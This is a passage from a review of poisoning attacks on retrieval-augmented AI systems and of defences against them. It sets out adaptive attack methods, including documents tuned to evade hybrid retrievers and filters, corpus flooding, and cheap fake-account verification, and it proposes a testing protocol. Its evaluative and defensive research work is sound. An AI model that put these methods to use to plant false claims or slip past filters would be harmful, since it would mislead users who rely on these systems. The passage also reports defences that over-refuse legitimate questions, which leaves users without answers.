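In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether this defence would stop an attack tuned only to similarity in meaning. The attack planted pairs of documents that promoted insecure practices, and it worked only if the system retrieved both for the target question. To count as stealthy, the documents also had to turn up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

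| Attack | Retriever | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to meaning | Meaning only | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned to meaning | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned to meaning and keywords | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton first tried to get around the hybrid retriever by adding keywords to the planted documents, but all 25 versions failed. If the testing had stopped there, Thornton could have claimed that the defence withstood an adaptive attacker. The attack that worked optimised the documents to match by both keyword and meaning.

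The original 38% and the later 20–44% are not directly comparable, because the first counts only retrieval while the second also requires stealth. Thornton compares them in the summary and concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder. But on either measure alone, the adapted attack did better against the defence than the old attack did without it.

The comparison is also unfair to the defence. The old attack had to compete with 67,941 documents and the new one with a sample of 2,000, where it is easier to rank highly. Thornton doesn't report how the new attack did against the meaning-only retriever on that sample, so we can't tell from the study how much protection the hybrid retriever gave.

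Testing with the old attack also couldn't show which α to choose, because the attack failed at all three settings tested. Thornton recommends 0.5 or less, but the adapted attack succeeded more often at lower values, with a success rate of 20% at 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3. Each setting had only 25 trials, so that order could change with more data, but these results are a poor basis for recommending the lower values.

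### Shortcuts in the test data

A defence can also do well because the planted texts are easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to their being false. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, the planted texts contained the target question word for word. In five more, they had some other giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated fragment. In two they had neither, and the published details of the other six weren't enough to tell.

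They then measured how much the copied question matters by deleting it from PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions and changing nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the texts. RAGuard, a filter that looks for unusual predictability and unusual similarity to the question, missed 76% of the planted texts, up from 19% before the deletion. It blocked about 6% of clean documents both times.

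TrustRAG's first stage hardly depended on this shortcut. In a test of its released code on ten passages per question, half of them planted, it removed 99.6% of the planted texts when they included the copied question and 98% when they didn't. The stage looks for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG's five texts per question are similar even without the copied question. An attacker who knew this would vary the texts or plant only one, so testing TrustRAG requires a different adaptive attack than testing RAGuard does.

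Which shortcut matters also depends on the corpus. Kumar and Sahaym built their own filter and tested it on medical and financial documents. Removing the copied question raised the filter's miss rate by about 1 percentage point on the medical set and 42 points on the financial set. Making the planted texts as long as the clean documents raised the miss rate by 98 points on the medical set and 1 point on the financial set. A tester who tried only one of these changes could conclude that the filter was sound.

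Their title refers to a second problem. Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random planted document a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But a filter in use also needs a threshold, and it blocks only the documents that score above it. Suppose planted documents score 0.9, clean ones score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the attacker lowers the planted documents' score to 0.3, the filter blocks none of them, even though its AUROC is still 1 because they still score higher than the clean ones.

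Something similar happened to their own filter on the medical set when they padded the planted texts to a normal length with shuffled words. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the miss rate at the chosen threshold went from 0% to 99%. A new threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents would have brought the miss rate down to 32%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the survey didn't report how many clean documents the defence blocked at the threshold it used.

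Kumar and Sahaym tested only 40 questions for each corpus and wrote their own versions of most of the filters. A mistake in an early version of one filter made it block most of the clean documents until they corrected it. Testers should use the original code where they can get it.

### Signals that an attack needs

Copying the question wasn't essential to PoisonedRAG, so the attacker could drop it without weakening the attack much. A filter should be harder to evade if it checks for something the attack depends on.

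In *Through the Stealth Lens* (ICML 2026), Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues tested their own filter against attacks designed to evade it. The filter measures attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes, and removes passages that attract far more of it than the rest. A few planted passages can change an answer only by influencing the model more than the legitimate ones do, so hiding that influence may weaken the attack. The researchers designed their attacks to leave less of a trace in the model's attention, and some still succeeded.

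The main tests of this filter may contain a shortcut too. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the planted documents contained the same fragment of text twice, which could attract attention by itself. The filter also removed 5% to 45% of clean passages, depending on the test. An attacker who floods the corpus might evade the filter by spreading the influence over many passages so that none stands out.

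### A test protocol

The following steps would have caught most of the problems above.

1. State what the attacker has. This includes what they know about the system, how many documents they can plant for each question, how many separate identities they control and what feedback they get. For the waiver question, the tester might assume someone who knows the voting rule, can publish ten pages on three websites and can ask the system 500 questions. Documents and identities need separate limits, because ten pages on one site are much easier to produce than ten sites. Feedback also matters a great deal. An attacker who could check up to 500 times per document whether Kumar and Sahaym's filter had let it through got 98% of the planted documents past it.

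2. Find out which signal the defence really uses, and adapt the attack to that. It helps to record what each layer does with each document, as Mohanty and colleagues did, and to run the layers separately as well as together. The tester should try several adaptations and report the failed ones too, along with how much effort went into them.

3. Check that the adapted documents still work as an attack. They must evade the defence, rank highly enough to be retrieved and still make the false claim. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests on medical documents, their filter missed every planted text that the system retrieved, but it retrieved only 18% of them. The attack therefore got through 18% of the time, not 100%.

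4. Run the adapted attack on the same system with the defence switched off. Set against the original attack's 79%, the 62% for TriShieldRAG looks like an improvement of 17 points. The right comparison is with the 56% that the adapted attack achieved without the defence.

5. Plant harmless documents as a control. They should match the poisoned ones in number, length and topic but make no false claim. In the news forecaster, neutral articles alone flipped 30% of forecasts towards "yes". The tester should also repeat the questions with nothing planted, to see how often the answers change by themselves.

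6. Choose the thresholds before the test, using separate questions, and report how many clean documents the defence blocks at those thresholds.

7. Report what happens to every answer, with and without an attack. Each one is either correct, the attacker's answer, some other wrong answer or a refusal, and the four shares should add up to 100%. A system that always refuses has an attack success rate of zero. When Kumar and Sahaym gave TrustRAG's filter the top five passages for each of 100 questions, with the copied question left in the planted texts, it removed every passage for 84 of them. That blocks the attack but leaves the model with nothing to read.

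8. Report the uncertainty. Mohanty and colleagues ran a pilot with ten questions and got success rates from 40% to 70% on identical inputs. Even a result of zero has a margin of error. If an attack fails 50 times out of 50, as Thornton's first one did against the hybrid retriever, the true success rate could still be about 6%, since 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 5%.

The tester should also use the model that the operator will deploy. Thornton gave five models the same 15 sets of poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded 47% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 93% with Llama 4.

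### Which strategies have faced such a test?

None of the four strategies has been through the whole protocol, but researchers have run parts of it for two of them.

| Strategy | Closest test by an attacker who knew the defence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised claim | None against an instruction to sort claims | False claims written to look as if someone has already checked them |
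| Corpus flooding | Coordinated documents against the auditor in *Cordon-MAS*, and extra articles against the news forecaster's median | An attacker who has to obtain separate websites or accounts |
| Authority mimicry | Listed publishers' names against an allow-list, and quotations from the trusted document against the citation check in *CiteShade* | A working signature system with real keys |
| Gradual credibility building | None in RAG, though Miao and colleagues tested something similar on crowdsourced labels | A source that is accurate first and false later |

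Flooding and mimicry weakened the defences in these tests, some much more than others. In most of the flooding tests, though, the researchers put the documents straight into the corpus. These tests therefore measured the effect of a given number of planted documents, but not how hard it is to plant them under names that look independent. Kumar and Sahaym include the number of identities in their description of the attacker, but did not vary it in their tests.

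The easiest gap to fill would probably be testing disguised claims. Park and colleagues already have five challenges in which the sorting instruction reduced adoption to about zero. A tester could rewrite the false write-ups so that their claims seem to have been checked, then run the same agents with the same instruction. The agents should also read true write-ups in the same style, to show whether the instruction makes them reject good advice.

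## How much does a defence raise the attacker's cost, and what do users pay for it?

An attack that succeeds 15% of the time may be worthless or very profitable, depending on what a wrong answer is worth to the attacker. An attack pays when

p × v × n > C,

where p is the chance that an answer to the targeted question repeats the false claim, v is what each affected answer is worth to the attacker, n is the number of answers the system gives before somebody removes the planted documents, and C is the cost of the attack. Rearranging this gives the break-even value

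v* = C/(p × n),

which is the least that an affected answer must be worth for the attack to pay.

A defence is cost-raising if it raises v* for the attacker's best available attack, because the attacker will switch to whichever attack has the lowest v* once the defence is in place. It solves the problem only if no attack is profitable at any value. A vote among sources lowers p, finding planted pages sooner lowers n, and requiring several websites or a long record raises C.

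### A rule that asks for five websites

Suppose someone sells a worthless antivirus program and plants web pages to get a search assistant to recommend it. Two thousand people ask for a recommendation before anyone removes the pages. One in a hundred of those who get the false recommendation buys the program, which brings in $20, so each false recommendation earns the seller an average of 20 cents. A website costs $42, which is $12 for a domain name plus $30 for an hour's work. These are round numbers for illustration.

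At first, one page is enough to change half the answers, so the attacker spends $42 and brings in $200. The operator then requires at least five independent domains to agree. The attacker now needs five domains, and the chance of success falls to 30% because the system must retrieve all five. The attack costs $210 and brings in $120, so the attacker loses money.

But the same five websites can also carry pages about other products. If software writes the extra pages for about 10 cents per question, covering 50 questions costs only $215.

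| Attack | Cost | Chance of success | Income | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, no rule | $42 | 50% | $200 | 4.2 cents |
| One question, five domains required | $210 | 30% | $120 | 35 cents |
| 50 questions, no rule | $43 | 50% | $10,000 | 0.09 cents |
| 50 questions, five domains required | $215 | 30% | $6,000 | 0.7 cents |

The rule makes the break-even value about eight times as high whether the attacker targets one question or 50. For one question, that is enough to stop the attack. For 50, the break-even value is still less than a cent. If the websites cost F in total and each of T questions adds m, then

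v* = F/(p × n × T) + m/(p × n).

Only the first term shrinks as the attacker adds questions. A defence is therefore more effective against a large campaign if it adds an expense for every question, for example by requiring a separate reputation for each subject. Reusing the websites is also risky for the attacker, because five domains that agree about 50 products are much easier to link to one owner, and the operator can then remove all the false claims at once.

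### What an attacker has to buy

AI has lowered the cost of writing more than any of the attacker's other costs. Park and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of their false write-ups. At 45 minutes a page and $30 an hour, the 250 pages in the last example would cost $5,625 to write, nearly as much as the attack brings in.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimated that running the *PoisonedRAG* attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, which gives the 10 cents per question used above. With GPT-4.1 the estimate was $96, and the texts succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o-mini. A write-up that fools a security agent probably needs more care than a false answer to a simple factual question. But even five minutes of human checking for each of the 250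 machine-written pages would cost only about $625 in labour.

The cost of fake identities depends less on writing. Many platforms text a code to check that a new account belongs to a real phone, and sellers offer numbers that get round this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. Verifying thirty accounts would therefore cost about $148 in Japan but $3 in the UK. In The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say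 researchers* (2025), Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's authors, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

An attacker can influence answers about Japan without paying the Japanese price if the platform accepts accounts from anywhere. Roozenbeek makes this point about Facebook, where someone can register in one country and post about another country's election. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, so buyers often need a local one, and verifications for those two apps cost about a dollar. If a system counts accounts as separate sources, an attacker can therefore add sources at the price of an account from the cheapest country it accepts.

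The listed prices somewhat understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer had to pay for every attempt, a working account from the first provider would cost nearly five times the listed price. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, so the more reliable verifications use physical SIM cards, which AI can't produce. But one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers can spread its cost, as the antivirus seller does with the cost of the websites.

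AI makes purchased fake accounts easier to run, because a language model can write varied posts and reply to other users. It can't make a new account two years old, but an attacker may be able to buy an old one.

Legal risk is harder to price. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply these numbers. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended Russian verifications. Sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

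### The price of stopping spam

The argument for raising attackers' costs is that people stop doing things that lose them money. Some computer scientists hoped to stop spam this way with proof-of-work, which requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for every message. A few seconds' delay would hardly bother someone writing to a friend but would slow down someone sending millions of messages.

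Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They put a spammer's costs, including wages, at about $2 per computer per day. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, but had once charged 0.1 cents and might do so again if spam became harder to send. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 messages a day would cover a computer's costs, so each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to hold the computer to that number.

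Even a cost of 0.1 cents per message wouldn't stop the most profitable spam. Roughly 0.003% of messages led to a sale, so an advertiser would pay about $33 per sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50, and one kind of fake medicine sold for $59.95 and cost $2.50 to make.

Spammers could also make other people's computers solve the puzzles. Laurie and Clayton considered a spammer with a million hijacked machines. Keeping spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes to solve.

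An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which is below both limits. But some people send far more than the average, and spammers would buy fast machines while many honest senders had slow ones. In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the scheme would have blocked legitimate email from 0.6% of them under the looser limit and 1.6% under the stricter one. Spammers can also compute all day, while most people switch on a computer and send several messages at once, so judged by hourly rates the scheme would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of users. Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof-of-work needs a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest users have to do and what abusers can do, but the gap in their analysis was a factor of four to eight.

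The five-domain rule doesn't do much better. An attacker has to pay for five domains, and an honest publisher has to pay for one. If the operator also requires an identity check or a two-year record, both need to spend more time or money. The attacker can spread that burden over 50 questions, but an amateur with one useful page can't. An attacker who hacks five established sites avoids most of it, as the spammer with hijacked computers does.

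In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposes requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter has already flagged as suspicious. A RAG system could similarly demand extra evidence only for suspicious claims, but this works less well because false claims needn't look suspicious. The system can more easily estimate how much harm a wrong answer could do, and demand more evidence when the potential harm is greater.

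### Attackers with one valuable target

The antivirus seller needs many small successes and will give up, or move to a less protected system, once attacking costs more than it earns. A defence that deters such attackers may therefore protect its own users by diverting the attack to another system's users.

An attacker with one valuable target has less reason to give up. Suppose a bidder in a company takeover would gain $1 million if a rival's research assistant misjudged the company's debts. If planted documents have a 5% chance of causing that mistake, the bidder can spend up to $50,000 before expecting a loss. The five websites in the earlier example cost $210. Even at 100 times that price, they would cost $21,000, and the bidder could still expect a profit.

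Lowering p would protect this target better, because at p = 0.1% the attack would be worth only $1,000. But showing with reasonable confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and most published tests use 100 questions. Legal risk may also deter the bidder more than it deters an anonymous scammer abroad, because a company caught planting documents could lose the deal and face prosecution.

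Political attackers may not care about profit. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifications rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They suspect that influence operations increased demand. If so, the higher price didn't deter these buyers, which makes sense because an election has a fixed date. Anton Dek, a lead author of the study, thinks expensive SIM cards probably reduce malicious activity. That is plausible, but the index measures the price and stock of verifications, not how many attackers give up.

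### What defences do to accuracy

Defences also have drawbacks for users, and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that these can be large. It tests seven defences against 13 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages per question. TrustRAG, the most effective defence overall, filters out groups of similar passages, then has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, it cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate from 62% to 5%.

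The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The figures for systems under attack are averages over the seven attacks that try to produce a particular wrong answer. Two of these attacks use planted instructions.

| Test set | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82 | 14 | 71 |
| HotpotQA | 92 | 6 | 59 |
| MS MARCO | 92 | 11 | 78 |
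| BoolQ | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| SQuAD | 93 | 4 | 50 |
| Natural Questions with five added correct texts per question | 98 | 69 | 71 |

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy with TrustRAG was usually more than 20% below that of an ordinary system under no attack. They don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, but the drop exceeds 20 on either reading for four of these six datasets, all except Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The largest drop, on SQuAD, is 43 percentage points, or 46% of the original accuracy.

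TrustRAG is still far better than no defence on the first five sets. It hardly helped on the last set, where the system had plenty of good evidence, and against one of the seven attacks it lowered accuracy from 87% to 67%. According to Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG's first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when none was planted.

Those comparisons mix the harm from the attack with the harm from the defence. The Phantom attack gives a better idea of the defence's share, because the retriever almost never fetched its planted texts from the five original sets. The system answered 97% to 99% of these questions correctly without a defence, and 58% to 90% with TrustRAG.

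On Natural Questions, the four defences that changed the way the system answers show a rough trade-off.

| Defence | *PoisonedRAG* success rate | Accuracy when Phantom's texts weren't retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 82% |

These figures probably exaggerate somewhat how much the defences worsen the system for users. The Phantom test used only questions that the undefended system had answered instead of refusing, which favours that system. Each question also contained a trigger phrase, so the questions weren't quite ordinary.

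Adding correct documents to the corpus protected the system without this loss. Five extra correct texts per question cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%, and thirty cut it to 3%. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG, which presents the truth as out of date, fell from 88% to 50% with five texts and to 20% with thirty. But the researchers knew which questions would be attacked and put the question at the start of every added text. An operator can't do that for every question, but could do it for questions about a bank's phone number or common drug doses.

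### When the right answer comes from an untrusted source

Defences that rank documents by source can lose accuracy in a different way. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on an AI assistant's memory, which stores past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant. The attack added three false exchanges for each of 120 questions. In one, the assistant gives the wrong number of playlists for the user's music account. The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory but cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that screened new memories for malicious content blocked none of them.

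The system's other defence scores each memory by a weighted sum, mainly of its similarity to the question and its trust level. The user's own conversations have a trust level of 0.7, and material from web pages, tools or other agents has 0. If w_s is the weight on similarity and w_t the weight on trust, an untrusted memory can outrank one of the user's own only if its similarity is higher by more than

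0.7 × w_t/w_s.

With the product's default weights (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), that margin is 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the question, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. The table shows accuracy with trust weighting off and with the new weights.

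| What came from untrusted sources | Trust weighting off | Strong trust weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The false memories | 30% | 48% |
| The false memories and harmless material that answered none of the questions | 32% | 70% |
| The evidence needed for the right answer, with no false memories | 86% | 4% |

In the last test, the system retrieved the necessary evidence for none of the questions and refused to answer about 96% of them. With the stronger weights, an untrusted memory had almost no chance of being retrieved, because some of the roughly 250 other memories on related subjects were always similar enough to the question to rank above it.

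Karunanidhi describes this as a constructed worst case. A real system would rarely get all its evidence from untrusted sources, but by the same arithmetic, a system that got 10% of its evidence from them would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. Patil's RAGShield formula has a similar effect. It caps an unsigned page's score at 0.1, so any primary legal text with a similarity above 0.1 outranks that page.

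The study tests a product of Karunanidhi's own company, but the results are not very favourable to it. They come from one system, and the attacker did not try to adapt.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. The limit should prevent a total loss when nobody is attacking, but it might help less during an attack. The system retrieved 15 memories per question, and an average of three were false, so a limit of three would have let in about as many. Even with a limit of one, the untrusted memory let in would probably have been false, because a false memory ranked first for every question when trust weighting was off.

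### New facts and lone reports

Users often need retrieval most when something has just changed and few sources can confirm it yet. A security agent that waits for three independent sources on a newly disclosed vulnerability will resist a false write-up, but it will also ignore a true warning until the third source appears. An attacker could break into a server during that delay.

Retrieving less can also protect a system. Zhang and colleagues found that FLARE, which has the model answer from memory first and retrieves documents only if the model isn't confident, was much harder to poison. This works well for facts that stay the same. But if the league really changed its waiver period to 48 hours, a model confident in 24 would answer without retrieving the new rule.

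Source-diversity defences also give little weight to lone reports, even when they aren't new, because a system that only counts sources can't distinguish a true lone report from a planted one. A doctor may be the first to describe a side effect, or a local reporter may be the only person to have attended a meeting. If every other page has copied an old mistake, the one accurate page will disagree with all of them.

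Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lone claims that contradict other sources are true. Rejecting all 1,000 is correct 98% of the time but discards every true claim. That may be acceptable for waiver periods, but it's a bad rule for drug side effects if missing one true report does more harm than checking 50 false ones.

### Attackers who want a refusal

A system that can't decide between conflicting sources can refuse to answer. Refusing is usually better than giving a false answer, and Karunanidhi considers it a defensible trade-off as long as the operator makes the drawback clear. But it doesn't always defeat the attacker, because a company may only want to keep a rival's product out of the recommendations, or may prefer that people get no answer about a safety recall.

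To include such attackers, replace p × v in the cost model with

(p_f × v) + (p_r × u),

where p_f is the chance of the false answer, p_r is the chance of a refusal and u is what a refusal is worth. Suppose a defence cuts false answers from 60% to 5% but raises refusals from 5% to 50%. If refusals are worthless to the attacker, the attack loses 92% of its value. If a refusal is worth half as much as a false answer, it loses only 52%.

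The benchmark includes attacks designed to cause refusals. Three of them made the undefended system refuse 59% to 87% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which did little against *PoisonedRAG*, cut the refusal rate to 8% or less, and TrustRAG cut it to 1% or less. With RobustRAG, the rate was still 53% under the attack that planted explicit instructions.

Those attacks try to make the model itself decline. If a defence refuses when sources disagree, attackers can also cause a refusal by planting enough pages to create a disagreement, which usually takes fewer pages than winning a vote. This attack may be hard to notice if the system often refuses anyway, as *Cordon-MAS* did on 40% of questions when nobody was attacking.

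A provisional answer limits what this kind of attacker gains. The system could answer that the rulebook gives 24 hours, and add that one page from yesterday reports a change to 48 hours that no other source confirms. A planted page can still spread a rumour, but the reader also gets the established answer and a warning that the change is unconfirmed. Software that acts on the answer needs its own rule for provisional claims, such as taking only steps that it can undo.

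### Matching the response to the stakes

The best response to an unconfirmed claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, B the loss from ignoring it if it's true, and L the loss from acting on it if it's false. The average loss is qB from ignoring the claim and (1 − q)L from acting on it. If a person checks the claim, the loss is H for the check itself, plus the loss from any mistakes that person makes.

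Suppose a single page recommends changing a setting to protect a company's server from a new attack, and there is a 30% chance that the page is right. Ignoring a true warning would cost $50,000, and following a false one would cost $10,000. On average, ignoring the page would then cost $15,000 and following it would cost $7,000. An engineer could test the setting in two hours for $200. If the engineer reached the wrong conclusion 10% of the time, mistakes would add $2,200 on average, bringing the total to $2,400, still much less than either alternative.

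A provisional answer is enough for a question about hockey waivers, because a wrong answer does little harm and nobody would pay $200 to settle the matter. For a drug dose, the harm from a wrong answer, L, can be so large that the system should send the question to a pharmacist or refuse to answer, even if the claim is probably true.

The 10% error rate is a guess, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Karunanidhi tested human reviewers. A human reviewer, like an automated check, needs evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as the server itself or a phone call to the manufacturer.

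Attackers can also overwhelm the reviewers. If planting texts for one question costs 10 cents and checking the resulting claim takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, the operator spends $10 for every 10 cents the attacker spends. The operator can spend less by grouping claims from the same publishers and checking a sample from each group. The most dangerous decisions should have their own queue, so that a flood of questions about antivirus software doesn't delay a question about a drug.
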